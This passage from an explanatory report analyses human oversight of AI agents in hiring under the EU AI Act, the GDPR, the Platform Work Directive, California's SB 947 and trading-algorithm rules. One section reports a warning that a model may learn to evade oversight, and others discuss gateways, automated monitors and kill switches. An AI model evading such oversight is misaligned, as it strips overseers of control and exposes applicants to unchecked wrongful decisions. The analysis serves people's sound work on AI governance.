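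The AI Act's text does not support a general rule that people must approve every high-risk action. It lists what overseers must be able to do "as appropriate and proportionate". Remote biometric identification is the only use for which it requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it. If legislators had wanted a general rule, they could have written the same requirement for the other uses.

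Nannini and colleagues conclude that whether a person must approve an agent's action in advance depends on the residual risk, the risk that remains after other safeguards. If that risk is acceptable without prior approval, monitoring and the power to intervene can be enough. If it isn't, for example because an irreversible action could violate someone's rights, the agent must wait for a person's approval.

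Two actions of the same type can need different levels of oversight. The paper criticises rules like "all financial actions require approval", which treat a small routine payment like a large suspicious one. In recruitment, rejecting an applicant who withdrew is less risky than rejecting one whose documents the agent couldn't open.

Waiting for approval need not stop all the agent's work either. Nannini and colleagues suggest holding back only the actions that depend on the pending one. While the recruiter reviews a proposed rejection, the agent could screen the next applicant, but it could not give the first applicant's interview slot to someone else.

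Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that stopping and monitoring can do this much. An automatic kill switch works only if somebody foresaw what should trigger it, and people can't follow an agent that acts much faster than they do. These problems are serious for an agent with open-ended tasks, but less so for the recruitment agent, which takes only a few kinds of consequential action, all of which a gateway can hold back.

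The gateway matters legally as well as technically. Nannini and colleagues warn that a model may have learned to evade oversight from examples in its training text or because training rewarded evasion. They therefore want oversight to rely on constraints outside the model, so an instruction in the prompt not to send unapproved rejections would not be enough.

On this reading, the agent can open files without approval, but rejections should wait until the recruiter approves them or has had a realistic chance to intervene. Sending them immediately and reviewing a sample on Fridays would be riskier for the company. Nannini and colleagues leave open whether Article 14 permits oversight based mainly on audits or whether the EU would have to amend it.

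### Can an automated reviewer count as human oversight?

Article 14 requires that "natural persons" can oversee the system, so an automated reviewer cannot be the overseer. The dispute is about how much of the work the reviewer can do for the human overseer.

*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026) opened a debate about Article 14 on a forum hosted by the European Commission, where contributors give their own views. One contributor, Remy Wehrung, argues that people need not perform every oversight activity themselves. Programs could record what the overseer saw and check that she could still intervene. *Article 14 at runtime* (Sirkkavaara, 2026), another post on the forum, compares this to how banks score every transaction automatically and pass a small fraction to staff. Sirkkavaara promotes his own open-source tool for scoring agents' actions, but the comparison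 is reasonable. The Act also supports this view, because it lets suppliers build oversight measures into the system.

However, the Act requires the company to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority. Mototsugu Shiraki, another contributor to the forum, points out that software can verify that a person made a decision but can't supply that person's reasons if nobody recorded them. Wehrung himself warns that if a company can't inspect its monitoring software, it has only moved the opacity from the agent to the monitor.

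Both sides can accept an arrangement in which the reviewer helps a person who remains in control. In the earlier example, the reviewer let about 99,400 of 100,000 actions through without an alert. If the recruiter sees only the alerts, no person oversees the rest, however good the reviewer is. The company has a much better case if the recruiter also helps set the reviewer's rules, checks a sample of what it allowed and can stop the agent.

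By reducing the residual risk, a reviewer can also affect whether an action needs approval. If the reviewer catches nearly all data leaks, the supplier can more easily justify letting the agent share files without asking. But a reviewer that caught only a tenth of wrongful rejections would not justify letting the agent issue rejections without approval.

### Who is responsible when several firms are involved?

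If the company uses a general office agent for recruitment even though the supplier has properly excluded that use, the company takes on the provider's duties. Nannini and colleagues advise suppliers of general-purpose agents either to exclude high-risk uses by technical means as well as by contract, or to design for the strictest rules that foreseeable uses would trigger. For example, a supplier could block connections to recruitment databases. This would protect applicants better than a clause in the terms of service, and the company would discover the restriction before rejecting anyone.

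Responsibility is harder to assign when the model, the agent and its tools come from different firms. Under the Act, the model's developer must document the model, the agent's supplier must assess the whole system, and the company using the system must follow its instructions. The supplier must also have written agreements with the firms that provide its components. This can work well if the supplier chose those firms and knows what it needs from them.

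Gardhouse and colleagues call the difficulty a "many-hands problem", because no firm sees the whole risk. The model's developer doesn't know which tools the agent will use, the supplier knows little about the model's inner workings, and only the company using the agent sees what happens to applicants. They argue that the Act doesn't require model developers to disclose enough information for hands-on oversight.

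The gap is widest for toolmakers. Both papers note that a firm offering an online service to agents is usually neither a model provider nor an AI system provider under the Act. Nannini and colleagues add that a supplier can't have a written agreement with a firm whose tool the agent finds only while running. Suppose the recruitment agent finds a website that translates foreign certificates, and the site mistranslates a forklift licence. The supplier never assessed the site, and the site's owner may have no duties under the Act.

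Testing can't close this gap either. An agent with *k* tools can combine them in up to *k*ⁿ ways over *n* steps. Over six steps, that means up to 4,096 sequences with four tools and 262,144 with eight. The company should therefore let its agent use only the tools that the supplier assessed, even if this makes the agent less versatile.

According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent that delegates to others may count as one AI system or as several, depending on whether the others are also sold separately. If the company buys a screening agent and a scheduling agent from different suppliers, each supplier may assess only its own product. The scheduling agent might be exempt from the high-risk rules, even though it acts on the screening agent's mistakes.

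Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act requires suppliers to specify oversight measures but does not clearly oblige deployers to carry them out. This seems too pessimistic, because the supplier must describe the measures in its instructions and the deployer must follow those instructions. A limit of 80 reviews per shift in the instructions would therefore bind the deployer. But an authority has little to enforce if the supplier writes only "ensure appropriate human oversight". Suppliers also have a commercial reason to be vague, since strict instructions make an agent more expensive to use.

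### What would show that oversight was effective?

A supplier can describe its oversight measures in documents before it sells the agent. Wehrung defends this approach, arguing that the most important decisions come early. If an agent can read, export and delete data, an authority should first ask why anyone gave it all three permissions. Sirkkavaara replies that reading, exporting and deleting can each look harmless and still add up to data theft, so an authority also has to see what the agent did with its permissions. Without that evidence, he says, the authority has only the supplier's own assurance.

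Nannini and colleagues also want a record of each action. Article 14 requires effective oversight while the system is in use, and a design document can't show that anyone exercised it. The record would include the proposed action, its risk, who was notified, what that person decided and why, and what happened next. They find that current compliance software either documents whole systems or blocks forbidden actions, and that none of it records who had authority over a particular action and how they used it.

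Phiri would also record the circumstances of each decision. Suppose a rejected applicant complains after six months. The log records "approved by recruiter", but not whether the scanned certificate was on her screen. Royce Priem, who replied to Phiri, notes that some facts exist only at the moment of decision, such as whether she could still stop the email. If the software doesn't save them then, nobody can recover them. But the records should contain no more personal data than needed, because they concern applicants and show how the recruiter works.

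Even a complete record can't prove that she would have noticed an error. Planted test errors could show this, but the Act doesn't require them.

There is still a legal argument for measuring catch rates. A supplier that relies on human review to make the residual risk acceptable must assume that reviewers catch some share of the errors. Over ten vacancies, the recruitment agent sends about 3,900 rejections, and about 20 are wrongful if the rate is 0.5%. Eight of those reach applicants if the recruiter catches 60% of them, and 17 do if she catches 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment. The supplier can't say which risk it has accepted unless somebody measures the catch rate.

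The main practical objection is that, according to Nannini and colleagues, there are no validated ways yet to measure oversight of several agents working together. Planted errors already work for measuring oversight of single rejections, and a supplier could combine 15 planted errors from each of 20 customers instead of waiting for one small company to collect enough. The combined rate would measure how well the approval screen works for recruiters in general, but not how well any one recruiter performs.

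### The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias

The Act names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the difficulties of turning this psychological concept into a legal duty, including how the Act divides responsibility between provider and deployer, and why authorities may find the awareness requirement hard to enforce.

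The recruitment case shows both problems. The supplier designs the screen and the training, but the company decides how many requests the recruiter handles and who complains when she is slow. If she approves wrongful rejections, the supplier and the company could each blame the other.

An authority would also struggle to prove a breach. A recruiter's mistakes don't prove that the supplier failed to make her aware of automation bias. She may have known about it and still followed the agent, or her screen may have hidden the evidence she needed.

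There is a case for such a modest duty, because no supplier could obey a law that required it to guarantee that people will be free of bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the Act's technical standards refer to the state of research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. This would give suppliers more concrete guidance, which could change with the evidence. But the evidence on individual remedies is mixed, so a standard would do better to require tests of the finished product than to prescribe a design. For example, the recruitment supplier could show recruiters some incorrect notes from the agent and report how many they followed.

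### Does required oversight legitimise flawed systems?

Ben Green makes a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that the vast majority of the evidence suggests people cannot reliably protect others from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. Rules that assume otherwise, he says, create a false sense of security, make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, and make the responsible vendors and policymakers less accountable.

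In recruitment, the danger is that the company buys an agent it knows is bad at reading foreign certificates, and defends the purchase by saying that a recruiter checks every rejection. The company might then blame her for the mistaken rejections she misses. Nannini and colleagues cite a similar warning by the legal scholar Fink that an overseer can become a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

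Green was writing about governments, before today's agents existed, but the experiments on approval fatigue and automation bias mostly support his view of what human overseers can do. His argument about accountability applies less directly to the AI Act, because the Act requires suppliers to reduce risks through design before relying on oversight, and it imposes its fines on companies. Oversight can still create a false sense of security, since a buyer who hears "human in the loop" may ask no further questions.

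One answer is to require evidence that oversight works before anyone relies on it. Green wants government agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to support any planned human oversight with evidence, before they adopt it. The recruitment company could similarly run the agent on an old vacancy without sending emails, plant wrongful rejections and decide beforehand what share its recruiters must catch. If they caught too few, it could improve the screen and test again, or limit the agent to booking interviews. The Act doesn't require such a trial, and the company would have to repeat it because a good result might not last.

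Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers are unreliable because they may lack competence or have harmful incentives. He finds that the Act addresses their competence but gives little guidance on how to make oversight effective. He proposes following democratic government, where institutions are designed on the assumption that officials will sometimes fail. For the recruitment company, this could mean that someone outside the personnel department hears applicants' complaints, an outsider regularly audits the recruiter's approvals, and no recruiter oversees the agent indefinitely.

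This is a good reply to Green because it doesn't depend on one alert person. But the people who check the recruiter, like a second reviewer, need to see the original applications, and they need enough authority to have the agent changed or withdrawn.

Public authorities could provide another check, but they will probably not examine most agents. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025 for all its work, while a German draft law proposed about 100 posts for the national authority. Rejected applicants can complain to a national authority, but the AI Act gives them no right to sue, so they have to sue under other laws.

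## Human review duties in data protection, labour and financial law

One such law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies to the recruitment agent. It has governed how organisations in the EU use personal data since 2018, and it restricts decisions about people made without human involvement. EU labour law sets similar duties for app-based work, and financial law regulates software that acts too fast for anyone to approve each step.

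### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In the leading judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

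A rejection by the recruitment agent is clearly a decision with a significant effect, because the GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without any human intervention as an example. Opening a CV is not a decision in this sense, so the article applies to the outcomes for 400 applicants rather than the agent's 2,400 tool calls.

The wording suggests that an applicant has to invoke the right, but the Court reads it as a prohibition in principle. The company can therefore break the rule even if nobody complains. An automated decision is lawful only if

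- it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person,
- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or
- the person has explicitly consented.

Unless a law specifically permits automated rejections, the company would have to rely on consent or the contract. Consent has to be free, and an applicant who expects to lose his chance if he refuses can hardly give it freely. The contract exception applies only if automation is necessary. In their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, the EU's data protection authorities gave the example of an employer with tens of thousands of applications, which may need software to sift out irrelevant ones before drawing up a shortlist. But a person could read 400 applications in 20 hours, so the company would struggle to show that automation was necessary. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the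 contract exception to cover decisions that a person could also have made.

Even when it relies on consent or a contract, the company must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give his point of view and contest the decision. It needs a further legal basis before the agent can use sensitive data, such as health data. If the agent marks an applicant down for a year of sick leave, the decision could therefore be unlawful even if he had agreed to automated screening in general.

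### The SCHUFA judgment

The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its customers decide whom to lend to.

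The Court disagreed, holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The score therefore played a "determining role", even though another company formally refused the loan.

The opposite answer would also have left a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have had to explain an automated decision to OQ, because it would not have made one. The bank could not have explained the decision to her either, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

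A screening firm that scores applicants for many employers would be in much the same position as SCHUFA. If the employers nearly always reject people with low scores, the firm is itself making automated decisions about applicants. It then needs one of the exceptions and has to answer applicants' questions about how it scores them.

The judgment applies less directly to a company that runs its own agent, because there is no second firm that could leave the applicant without an explanation. But the agent's output can play a determining role even within one company, depending on the facts. A 2023 Verfassungsblog commentary points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of how banks behave, so the result could differ for an employer whose recruiters really weigh the agent's output against other evidence.

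### When the recruiter's approval counts

The 2018 guidelines deal with this situation. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. On that reading, the recruitment company's options look like this:

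| What happens to a rejection | Is it solely automated? |
|---|---|
| The agent sends it, and the recruiter reads a sample on Fridays | Yes |
| The email waits 30 minutes and goes out unless she stops it | Almost certainly, if she never looked at it |
| She releases 390 rejections with one click | Very probably |
| She reads the agent's note on each applicant and approves | Open to dispute, because the note may determine the outcome |
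| She opens the application, forms her own view and can overrule the agent | No |

The 30-minute hold might be enough for the AI Act, under which the recruiter's realistic chance to intervene can count as oversight. But Article 22 of the GDPR requires her to take part in the decision, and she hasn't done so if the email goes out while she is at lunch. Adding an automated reviewer doesn't help, because no person takes part in its decision either.

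A shortlist can have the same problem. If the hiring manager reads only the ten applications that the agent ranked highest out of 400, the agent has in effect rejected the other 390, regardless of who signs the rejection emails.

How often the recruiter disagrees with the agent is a poor measure of her role. The banks in SCHUFA almost never lent to people with low scores, but even a flawless recruiter would approve almost everything if the agent were usually right. A record of the documents she opened, together with her results on planted test errors, would be better evidence. These results could also count against the company. If she catches only one planted error in ten, the company will find it hard to argue that her judgement determines who gets rejected.

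Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act sets such a test. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws fall short on the quality of human oversight. The company still has a strong reason to take the question seriously, because a breach of Article 22 of the GDPR can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is more than the maximum fine for breaching the AI Act's oversight duties.

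### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. It would apply to a food delivery platform that used an agent to manage its couriers, but not to the company that needs a warehouse manager.

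The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's contract or account, and any other equally detrimental decision. Unlike Article 22, this rule has no exception for consent. But the directive does not specify how independently the person has to judge. If a manager confirms every account closure the agent proposes, a court might well ask, as in SCHUFA, whether the manager or the agent really made the decision.

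The rules on overseers are more demanding than the AI Act's. Platforms need enough staff to oversee automated decisions effectively, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override them. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline overseers for doing this job. If a recruiter worked for a platform, this rule would help her when she kept stopping rejections while the hiring manager complained about delays. At least every two years, platforms must involve workers' representatives in evaluating how automated decisions affect workers. If platforms find a high risk of discrimination, they must take steps to prevent it, such as changing the system or ending its use.

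Workers can also start a review themselves. Suppose the agent recommends closing a courier's account for repeated late deliveries, and a manager agrees:

1. The platform gives the courier written reasons by the day the closure takes effect.
2. He can discuss the facts with a contact person who has the authority to deal with the case.
3. If he requests a review, the platform must send a reasoned written reply within two weeks.
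4. If the closure infringed his rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate him.

The deadlines conflict if read literally. The platform must reply within two weeks of the courier's request, but it must correct a wrongful decision within two weeks of making it. If it closes his account on March 1 and he makes his request on March 10, the correction is due on March 15, but the reply is not due until March 24.

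Job applicants get less protection. Before recruitment begins, a platform must tell them which automated systems it will use, and once it begins, the platform may not, for example, use those systems to process data about their emotional state. The directive expressly extends these two rules to recruitment, but not the requirement for a human decision or the right to a review. A rejected applicant would therefore probably have to rely on the GDPR.

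A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, and member states had until December 2, 2026, to pass that legislation. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as finished, while eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reported on December 3 that only four countries had met the deadline. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the same research, names Lithuania as the fourth and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive.

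The Commission can take governments to court for transposing directives late, and in 2025 the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay in transposing the whistleblower directive. Until Germany acts, if an algorithm closes a courier's account there, the courier depends mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR.

### California's law on automated dismissals

On September 30, 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on July 1, 2027. Under the enacted text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

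The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system, that a person corroborated the output, and whom to contact. If an employee or authority shows in a legal case that the employer used such a system for the decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This is useful because employees rarely have access to the records they would need to prove that the review failed.

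The law does not cover hiring, so it would not apply to the recruitment agent's rejections. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that a broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would have covered hiring and independent contractors.

California is more specific than the GDPR about what the reviewer has to do, but its rule may not catch errors in the system's own data. The reviewer may corroborate the decision with the data behind the system's output or with other relevant information, such as personnel files, and the law appears to accept either check. Suppose an employer's agent checks whether its forklift drivers have valid certificates, cannot read one driver's scan and recommends dismissing him. A reviewer who looks only at the agent's data will find "no certificate" and confirm the mistake, even though the certificate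 is in the driver's personnel file.

The law also leaves unclear when the duty to corroborate begins, because it doesn't define "primarily relies", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out. An employer could claim that a manager gave the system's score only 40% of the weight, even if she had never overruled it. The civil penalty is just $500 per violation, so 40 unlawful dismissals might cost $20,000 if each counts as one violation. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages in court.

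### Rules for software that trades on its own

Trading software can send many orders in the time a person needs to read one. EU financial law therefore does not require anyone to approve each order. Instead, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied to investment firms since January 2018, regulates how firms test, limit, watch and stop the software. Most of its main controls have an equivalent for the recruitment agent:

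| What a trading firm must have | Equivalent for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|
| Tests before launch, and a designated person who authorises the launch and every substantial update | Someone tries each update on old applications before approving it |
| Automatic limits on an order's price, value and volume, and on the number of messages | The gateway caps emails and status changes |
| A switch-off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person turns the system on again | The agent waits after 25 rejections |
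| Live monitoring by the responsible trader and by an independent risk function, with alerts within five seconds | The recruiter and someone outside the personnel department receive the same alerts |
| A function that immediately cancels all unexecuted orders | One command withdraws every unsent email |
| Enough trained staff, and a yearly review of the whole arrangement | Trained deputies, and a yearly audit with planted errors |

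The rules also allow the firm to send an order that its limits have blocked, but only in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has verified the order and a designated person has authorised it. The recruitment company could use the same procedure when the hiring manager wants to release a batch of emails that the gateway has stopped.

A test on old applications would probably have revealed that the software update left the agent unable to read scans. If it hadn't, the limit of 25 rejections and the alerts would have contained the damage.

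Such controls would do little to catch a single misread certificate, however. Software can compare an order's price and quantity with market figures, so it can block an offer to buy a share at ten times its current price. It has no comparable figure for judging whether a rejection is fair. If two of the agent's 390 rejections are wrongful, it has rejected 97.5% of applicants instead of 97%, a difference that no numerical limit would detect.

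The losses also fall on different people. A trading firm usually pays for its own software's mistakes, at least at first, so it has a reason to set tight limits even without a regulator. When the recruitment agent makes a mistake, the applicant bears most of the loss. A firm that has bought the wrong shares can usually sell them at a measurable loss, but the company can't give the applicant a job that someone else has already accepted.

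The trading rules are therefore a good model for the agent's routine tool calls, such as opening files and updating records, where limits and alerts can replace most approvals. Limits and alerts don't satisfy Article 22 for rejections, because a rejection is a decision about a person, and capping rejections at 25 an hour doesn't ensure that anyone reads the applications.
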